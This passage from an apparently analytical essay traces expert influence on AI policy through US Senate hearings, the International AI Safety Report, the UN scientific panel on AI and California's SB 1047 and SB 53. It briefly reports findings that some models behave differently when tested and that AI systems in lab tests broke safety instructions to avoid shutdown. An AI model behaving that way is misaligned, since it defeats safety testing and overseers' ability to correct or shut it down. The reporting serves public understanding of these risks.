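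The scope of the licences is more informative, because Altman and Marcus disagreed about it. The senators gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's current model, as an example of what the regime would cover, which was much closer to Marcus's position than to Altman's. This is probably the framework's best evidence that an outsider prevailed over a developer, although Hawley was already so hostile to big technology companies that he might have wanted GPT-4 included anyway.

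Amodei is the most likely source of the framework's part on national security, since no outside witness asked for it. But the US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Hawley pressed Amodei to go further than he had proposed. Russell asked for a kill switch. Blumenthal remarked at the hearing that Microsoft called this kind of requirement "safety brakes", and the framework used Microsoft's term for Russell's request.

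Other provisions came from neither group. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* describes a right for individuals to sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, civil-rights violations and other harms. Hawley and Blumenthal had discussed this between themselves, and when Blumenthal raised it in July, the witnesses merely nodded. The framework also denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, Blumenthal credits earlier witnesses with persuading him and Hawley to introduce a separate bill on this. Those witnesses may not have changed his mind, however, because he had named Section 230 as a past mistake in May, before they testified. He had also already called for testing, disclosure of risks and access for independent researchers.

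Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as not enacted, based on a copy from September 2024.

### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary hearings, with their short rounds of questions, were too slow for AI. In the autumn of 2023 he and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums", which more than 150 people attended. The first, on 13 September, had roughly twenty guests. About half were current or former technology executives, including Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Most of the others led unions, civil-rights groups or entertainment bodies. Only a few were researchers, including Deborah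 Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems.

Hawley stayed away and called the event a giant cocktail party for big tech. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that it took place behind closed doors. Schumer, who had seated the companies' critics at the same table, replied that privacy allowed a more candid discussion. He reported afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, a question that by then no longer divided the companies and their critics.

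Later forums had more academics, including Bengio and Russell at the December forum on catastrophic risk. But the first forum, which had the fewest independent scientists and the most famous executives, got most of the publicity. Because the senators met in private, there is no full transcript to check for outsiders' influence.

### An executive order and a roadmap

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that his successor later revoked. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that level. The order did not require a licence or give officials a new power to block a release.

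The duty to share test results resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made at the White House in July to test their models before release and share information about risks. Blumenthal had called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and the order made part of them compulsory. This provision has the clearest link to the companies, although officials had negotiated the commitments and may have wanted mandatory reporting from the start.

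Two other parts of the order look more like the work of outsiders. The order required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, which is close to what the pause letter had requested in March, although Altman and two colleagues suggested something similar in May. The passages on discrimination built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office had published in 2022. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had left academia for the government, led that work. Her influence is easier to trace than that of any professor who testified in 2023, and it came from her government post.

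Schumer's group published its roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Its most specific proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. The senators took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had finished its work in 2021, before ChatGPT and the forums. The senators left most questions of regulation to the committees and did not propose the licensing agency that Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell had supported.

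Congress finished its term in January 2025 without passing a law on frontier models or creating the licensing agency that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for. That May, he testified before another Senate committee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he and three other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) recalled his earlier proposal for a licensing agency and described the new hearing as all about winning the global AI race.

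## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

In November 2023, Britain asked Bengio to lead a report telling governments what scientists knew about frontier AI and where they disagreed. By 2026 he also co-chaired a United Nations scientific panel on AI. These are among the most official roles that outside experts have had in AI policy, and no chief executive of an AI developer has held either. But both groups of scientists only describe the evidence, without telling governments what to do about it.

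### The commission at Bletchley Park

Sunak and von der Leyen both went into the Bletchley Park summit wanting an expert panel like the IPCC. The countries there agreed to support something smaller, a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the report because it was hosting the summit. All the countries present welcomed this plan, according to the UK government's account of the meeting.

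Bengio had won a Turing Award and already advised the UN on science. Earlier that year he had also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, so Britain was asking someone with a firm view about catastrophic risk to assess the evidence for it. That is a fair objection to his appointment, although by late 2023 it would have been hard to find an equally prominent AI researcher who had not taken a side.

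Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on Hogarth's taskforce. Hogarth recalled in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce second progress report* that when he arrived in June 2023, his department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, who had three years of experience. By the autumn, the team had a combined 150 years of experience. The US government announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration later renamed it. Governments and developers also agreed on a plan to test models before and after release. The UK government said public bodies would take part, particularly where a model might threaten national security or public safety.

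Scientists at these institutes are outside experts too. They can reach ministers more easily than professors can, since they work for the government. But like other evaluators, they depend on developers for access to the models.

### How the scientists write the report

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, visited Bengio in Montreal in February 2024, according to a UK government announcement. During the trip, her government published the rules for his report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the report summarises the scientific literature on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Its writers should work openly, except where governments need to protect confidential or classified information.

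Britain provides the secretariat that supports the authors, through the institute now called the AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition also has a British ministry's report number. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Britain agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term home for it. A year later, it was still in the British institute. This arrangement gives the British government some leverage over the report, even if it never uses it, because it could withdraw the staff if it lost interest.

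Bengio leads the writers, who come mostly from universities and research organisations. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include people from Oxford, Berkeley, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Governments do not choose the writers, but each participating government nominates one person to a separate Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

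The nominees advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Some are professors and others are close to government. Canada nominated Mona Nemer, its chief science adviser, and Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The nominees give the writing team a contact in each country who already knows the report, which helps it reach more people.

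Companies and civil-society groups also contribute. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names four such contributors from Australia alone, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. None of these groups can insist on a change, because the independent experts led by Bengio had "full discretion over the report's content" (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts can also keep a sentence about a country's industry if its government objects.

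The report's authors also decide which evidence is good enough. As Bommasani points out, they can use work that has not been peer reviewed, meaning checked by other scientists before a journal accepts it. They look for original and influential work by researchers who are open about their methods, the work's limits and opposing views. Because the field moves so fast, requiring peer review would have excluded much of the newest evidence, including most of what developers publish about their own models. But without that requirement, readers depend more on the authors' judgement, so it matters more who the authors are.

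The report contains no policy recommendations. Bommasani adds that its authors look for points scientists already agree on, but do not run a process to create new agreement. He thinks others should do that, since the report already takes more than a hundred people many months to produce.

### Five publications in 21 months

| Date | Publication | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Summit in Seoul |
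| January 2025 | First full report, by 96 experts | Summit in Paris |
| October 2025 | First update, on capabilities and risks | None |
| Late 2025 | Second update | None |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report, by more than 100 experts | Summit in India |

The report's writers added the two updates because the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as they wrote when the first update came out, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The updates partly address the complaint about slowness, but an update can't do much for a legislator who votes the month before it appears.

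The most disputed subject in the International AI Safety Report is whether people could lose control of AI. The interim edition said that experts disagreed about how likely this was. The January 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it. But experts were sharply divided over the next several years, with some calling loss of control implausible and others calling it likely.

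By February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) had announced that some models could tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, which makes safety tests harder to trust. Bengio told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

The International AI Safety Report had moved from reporting how worried experts were to reporting what models had done. That is progress, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a sceptic can accept that models behave differently in tests and still think that people will keep control of them. The observation does weaken the reassurance that testing would reveal a dangerous model.

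The report could also be criticised for emphasising distant catastrophes over existing harms, although the 2026 edition covers fraud, job losses and sexual images made without consent. It cites a study of 20 popular apps that digitally undress people in photographs, 19 of which specialise in images of women. Bengio's office acknowledges that the report concentrates on risks rather than benefits. Bengio himself thinks the public and the media give too little attention to how companies and politicians could use AI to entrench their power.

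### Who uses the report

The International AI Safety Report had wide reach among governments, which commissioned it, nominated its advisers and scheduled summits around it. Government actions that resulted from the report are much harder to find.

The clearest official citation is in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which cites the first update from October 2025. The panel also writes that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence on a risk is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio's team had used the same phrase in January 2025. However, Bengio led the writing of the update and co-chairs the UN panel, so this is largely one group of scientists drawing on its own earlier work. The citation still shows how an idea can move from an expert report into a document that the UN sends to every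 government.

Evidence of an effect on the agenda is weaker. In July 2026, a group of policy specialists met privately to discuss that summer's AI summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw different forums converging on the same risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and credited this partly to the safety report and the UN panel's report. The participants follow the subject closely, but their remarks are anonymous, and the previous year's cyberattacks and deepfakes could have produced the same convergence without any report.

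That June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to the G7 summit, where they discussed regulation with the heads of government over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. Executives with that access can ask a president to adopt or drop a particular rule, whereas Bengio, as chair of the report, can offer 220 pages of evidence but does not say which rule it supports.

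In his interview with Transformer, he discussed the findings as chair, then said he was speaking as an ordinary researcher when he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. Journalists and ministers probably remember what he said better than which role he was speaking in.

### The United States withholds its backing

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which was named in the 2025 edition, did not reply when a reporter asked why. Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, and 29 did for the 2026 edition.

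It seems more likely that the administration was leaving another international project than that it disliked something in the text. In January it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Nine days after the report came out, the United States also voted against the UN's AI panel, which had not yet written anything.

The decision had no legal effect because the report is not binding. But it made the report less useful as a common reference for governments, since most leading AI developers are American. The report still came out, and nothing in it had to be changed to win American approval.

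### A scientific panel at the United Nations

The UN panel was first recommended by an expert advisory body on AI, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up in 2023. The body proposed an international scientific panel the following year. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, member states then committed to creating one. One of the advisory body's two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google, so the recommendation did not come only from outside experts.

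On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution creating the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote that day on a different resolution and was the only country to oppose it. It could also have demanded a vote on the AI resolution, but did not.

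More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently. He recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026.

This time the United States objected. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection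 applied more to what governments might later build on it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank.

Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two are American and two are Chinese. The panel chose Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Both had publicly backed the 2025 red-lines call for governments to ban some uses of AI, but the panel could not call for bans.

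The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They found that AI's abilities were improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had broken their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. This finding was a notable success for people who had warned of catastrophic risk since 2023, because most of the world's governments had appointed the panel's members.

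In a press briefing that the United Nations transcribed, reporters kept asking what governments should do. The US government had just let Anthropic restore the models it had withdrawn in June. A journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel did not recommend an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. He said it would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa admitted that this might sound like a cop-out, but argued that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

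Her argument is reasonable, but avoiding recommendations did not win American support, because the United States had voted against the panel before it had written anything. Avoiding them may have helped with other countries. China voted to appoint the panel, and might well have opposed one that proposed rules for Chinese companies.

Others at the UN can make recommendations, and Guterres told governments at the same briefing not to wait. A week later, in Geneva, he called for a global system to govern AI. The scientists presented their findings there to the first Global Dialogue, which all 193 member states could attend. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The organisers had asked for written views and received more than 1,500 submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own capacity first. This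 suggests that many governments were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

The panel's sharpest critics are other outside experts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's members have not published declarations of their interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The critics stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture, but they complain that the panel asks readers to trust it without giving them a way to check.

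They have a point about companies. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members, out of 40, whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Any of the four who works for a developer is an insider, even when serving in a personal capacity. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, but they may know more about how companies train and test models, which could give their opinions extra weight in discussions. Without declarations of interest, readers cannot tell which subjects the four worked on.

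Tucker and colleagues also criticise how the panel handled disagreement. The General Assembly asked it to document both consensus and disagreement, but its members mostly published what they could agree on, noting that not everyone endorsed every point. Ressa's description supports this criticism. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree build "toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. The report's warnings are more credible because cautious members accepted them, but readers can't tell how many members were much more worried than the text suggests, or how many were less worried.

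Critics object to the scope of the panel's report much as Gebru objected to the pause letter. They think the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less space to the harms of existing systems, and they note that these priorities match the research of some of its best-known members. Much of the report covers other subjects, including child safety, human rights, jobs and the unequal spread of AI between rich and poor countries. But the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its subjects, so critics cannot tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the panel's membership.

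The critics are also uneasy about evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel warns that companies carry out many safety assessments of their own products, yet it relies heavily on test scores and on estimates of how fast AI agents are improving. Some of this criticism goes too far, because METR, which publishes a leading estimate of that kind, is an independent evaluator. But METR needs companies' cooperation to test their newest models, so the critics are right to want the panel to explain how it judged such evidence.

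The panel has offered some safeguards. Its members promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues want more safeguards, including a conflict-of-interest committee, published records of discussions, and pooled government funding. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain urged the members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Five months later, the critics still found no clear account of those rules in the report.

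One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, had a stake in the subject too. She and her colleagues disclose that she sat on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating the panel.

### How the climate panel differs

Politicians and scientists often compare these bodies with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows which features of the IPCC the AI scientists did not copy.

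| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Governments and organisations nominate, a bureau selects |
| Who decides the text | The experts | The experts | The experts, but governments approve the summary |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI | Climate science, effects and responses |
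| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Five to seven years |

The largest difference between the climate and AI panels is government approval. Scientists write the climate panel's full assessment, but governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this the climate panel's sharpest independence problem, because a government that dislikes a finding can try to weaken it. They say it is unclear whether governments filter the AI panel's work in a similar way. The AI panel says its members had full discretion over what went into the preliminary report, which suggests that governments do not.

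Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a sentence it has already accepted, such as one about rising temperatures. The AI scientists gave up this advantage. No government has approved any sentence in either AI report this way, so any government can ignore the findings without contradicting itself. With a formal veto, however, the United States could have blocked the 2026 safety report or bargained over its wording, instead of merely staying away.

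The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the UN panel's annual report and add footnotes. This was meant to give the report political legitimacy without losing its scientific independence. Developing countries also wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say over nominations, according to Oweke, who had represented them in UN negotiations on AI. Richer countries resisted any channel for government influence. The resolution left the panel's working methods largely undefined, whereas a plenary of member states sets the climate panel's rules.

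Those rules help the climate panel handle disagreement. Bommasani explains that the panel's authors meet repeatedly to look for agreement and do not vote. When they fail to agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty, each tied to a range of probabilities, and they may describe rival interpretations. They also disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee. The UN's AI panel could handle disagreement and disclosure the same way without giving governments any control over its conclusions.

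The climate panel's slow schedule would be harder to copy, because an AI report produced that slowly would describe models that nobody uses any more. The schedule leaves time for several rounds of outside review, and Bommasani links the panel's six assessments to agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The AI scientists chose to publish faster, so fewer people check their drafts and governments have less time to study each report before the next one arrives.

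The climate panel's original mandate was also broader. In 1988, the UN asked it to make recommendations as well as review the science, and to suggest elements for a possible climate treaty. Neither group of AI scientists has received such a request. The UN's AI panel plans to present its first comprehensive report to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Governments have not yet scheduled a third Dialogue.

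## California: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a law

Outside experts took a more direct part in lawmaking in California than on the two international panels, whose members describe risks and leave the rules to governments. In 2024 they argued publicly for and against a state bill on frontier models, and in 2025 several of them worked on a report from which legislators copied sentences into a law. Governor Gavin Newsom counts 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, so a state law can reach most American developers even when Congress does nothing.

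### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California usually means helping to draft a bill and campaigning for it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

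The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, the same number of operations as in Biden's executive order. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which looks back at the earlier bill, developers of such models would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began;
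- be able to shut a model down;
- assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

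People disagreed about how heavy a burden this was. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought it mostly meant having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This describes the protocol fairly but understates the liability, which worried developers more.

### Scientists for and against

In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of the bill. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and complained that dangerous AI systems faced fewer rules than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". They mostly argued that the bill demanded little. It didn't require licences, or permission to train or release a model, and companies would assess their own risks. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for licences a year earlier, so for them the bill was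 a compromise.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped to start the modern boom in AI, argued against the bill in Fortune the same month. She made four main points:

1. Developers would be liable for misuse that they could not foresee.
2. The shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
3. Universities would suffer, because their researchers depend on such models.
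4. The bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes, and chose its models by an arbitrary threshold of cost and computing power.

The final bill weakened the second point, because it only required developers to be able to shut down models under their control. The third point was stronger than it looked, because although universities were unlikely to spend $100 million on training a model, many professors used models that Meta gave away, and Meta might have stopped releasing them if the bill had become law.

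Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and founded Google's deep-learning team, wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. His example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's maker can't make the bomb safe and shouldn't be held responsible for it. He drew on the work of two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written that safety is not a property of a model.

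The motor example shows where the two sides differed. Rules for uses work well for a hospital or a bank, which can register and submit to inspection, but badly for someone trying to make a chemical weapon, who will ignore them. In that case, the developer may be the last party a regulator can reach. Ng would reply that the developer can't reliably stop such a person either. Who is right depends partly on how much a model adds to what that person could already find out, and in 2024 there was little public evidence about that. Wiener thought the danger was clear enough. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms covered by the bill, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier for them.

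The developers disagreed with each other too. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged to the federal government and that California risked driving engineers away. Musk, by then the head of xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic offered its support in exchange for changes, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have enforced the rules. They replaced it with the smaller board before a committee vote, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. The change is very clear evidence that Anthropic, which was not trying to defeat the bill, influenced its text.

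### Whose arguments did Newsom use?

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He explained the veto in a three-page letter to the state senate. He named no scientist or company in it, but most of his arguments had already appeared in public.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected first that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by risk, a criticism Li had made in August. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a strange reason for a veto, because someone who fears small models should want the bill to cover them too, which Li did not want.

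He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Ng had made a similar argument, but Christina Montgomery of IBM made it before him, telling the Senate in May 2023 that she preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Newsom's third objection was that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had pressed the same point in a letter to him, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite both the letter and the veto message as examples of this approach, which they think can delay the rules that would produce evidence. Academics also favoured the approach, including Li, who co-wrote an article that year asking for a high standard of evidence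 before governments adopt far-reaching policies.

Newsom did not mention open-weight models or university research, which Li had discussed in much of her article. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating threats to national security, and said that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. That goes against OpenAI's main argument. He also accepted the central point of the bill's supporters, that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

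The reasons Newsom gave therefore match those of Li, Ng and the members of Congress better than those of OpenAI. Li's views also had some reach, since Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited her when opposing the bill in August. But a governor can use a professor's argument in a veto message to justify a decision he made for other reasons. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, places the veto amid "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley. Li and most of the large developers wanted the same result, so the veto can't show which of them Newsom listened to.

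The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

### The governor's working group

That month Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to advise the state on guardrails for AI. Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's supreme court. Chayes is the dean of computing at Berkeley. Li was a prominent opponent of the bill and had a commercial interest as a co-founder of the AI start-up World Labs. Newsom chose none of the four people who had signed the letter supporting the bill.

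*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard or Carnegie. They include Deborah Raji, one of the few researchers at Schumer's first forum. Another 24 people reviewed a draft, including Bengio, Lessig, Helen Toner and Narayanan, whose argument Ng had used. Reviewing the draft did not mean endorsing it, but it let people from both sides of the dispute object to parts of it before the public saw it.

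The group published the draft in March 2025 and invited comments. It received more than 60, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. Some commenters thought that AI companies behaved better than the tobacco and oil companies in the group's historical examples. Others doubted that California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. The group then made changes, including a stronger warning against thresholds based only on computing power, and published the final report on 17 June.

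"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" included no new experiments. It relied on the first full edition of the international report that Bengio led for facts about what AI could do, and compared cases from other industries to draw lessons about policy. Oil companies, for instance, had studied climate change privately and known more than the governments that were supposed to regulate them. The report concluded that governments should use companies' expertise but have someone else check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

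The experts also reported that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, much of it from developers. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Still, it took outsiders, whom the governor had asked for evidence, to collect these disclosures and turn them into advice about regulating the companies.

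"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" did not argue for or against any bill and offered eight principles instead. In Pielke's terms it was an attempt to be an honest broker, although a report that makes recommendations is already partly advocacy. It recommended that companies publish more about their data, safety, security, testing and effects on the economy. It also supported outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents, similar to the systems used for aircraft and medicines.

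### Tracing the report into SB 53

Wiener had already introduced another bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Until the summer it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, two ideas from SB 1047. In July he amended the bill to incorporate the working group's findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It became the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

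The statute itself, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), opens with a list of findings that credits the working group by name. Five of these findings reuse the group's principles. One, a sentence of 24 words about aligning incentives, is identical. In the others, the interesting part is what legislators left out:

- The group wrote that transparency could advance accountability, competition and public trust "as part of a trust-but-verify approach". The legislature kept the three benefits and dropped the approach.
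- The group named three instruments: whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information. The legislature named only the first and the last.
- The group wanted incident reports to help governments modernise their powers of regulation and enforcement. The legislature mentioned only monitoring.

The legislature took the opening phrase of a sixth finding, about companies' internal research, from the report's passage on oil companies. In the report, the phrase introduces a warning that companies studying the effects of their own technology can end up knowing far more than the public. The legislature replaced that warning with a statement that information would benefit public trust in AI.

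All of these edits remove a suggestion that somebody should check on the companies. The drafts don't show who asked for the changes. Findings have no direct legal force, but the binding parts of the law follow a similar pattern.

| Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they manage risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments for each new model | Adopted |
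| They should disclose how they protect model weights | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
| They should disclose how much access outside testers had and how independent they were | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved | Weakened |
| Outsiders should assess risks | The framework must describe the company's approach to using outsiders; no audit | Weakened |
| Researchers who test models need legal protection | Nothing | Dropped |
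| Companies should disclose data sources and economic effects | Nothing | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers need protection, perhaps including contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers such dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Developers must report incidents and users may, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report | Adopted |
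| Computing power should not be the only threshold, and general company measures are a poor one | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Weakened |
| Governments should be able to update thresholds | A state department recommends changes each year; legislators decide | Weakened |

The judgements in the last column are rough, because the group often wrote that policymakers could consider a measure without quite recommending it. The entry on thresholds is the most awkward for Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by cost and computing power. The law he later signed uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties.

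The table also can't show which provisions came from the report. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections, published safety plans and incident reports, so Wiener might have put all three into SB 53 anyway. A minor provision about how to revise the thresholds is better evidence of the report's influence. The working group had advised policymakers to ask three things about any threshold: how early a company can know that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three questions in the same order, so they very likely came from the report.

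A stronger version of the bill existed in July. The Assembly committee then added a yearly outside audit from 2030, which it described as implementing the working group's recommendation on third-party assessment. By September the audit had gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis under the same title, lists it among many changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They also:

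- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered;
- made companies' assessments of the models they use internally confidential.

By contrast, one change broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July text to more than 50.

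Outsiders and part of the industry disagreed about the audit, and that part of the industry prevailed. The opponents listed in the committee's analysis were mostly trade associations, such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. The only frontier developer listed was Anthropic, as a supporter. The group's position was also less firm than the committee suggested. The group called outside assessment essential but had not proposed a compulsory yearly audit, and commenters had warned it that the auditing profession was immature.

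### Rules that companies already followed

SB 53 requires much that leading developers were already doing. The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Developers must also publish a report on each new model, but they can do this in a system card, a document that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already released with their models. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards and must describe them.

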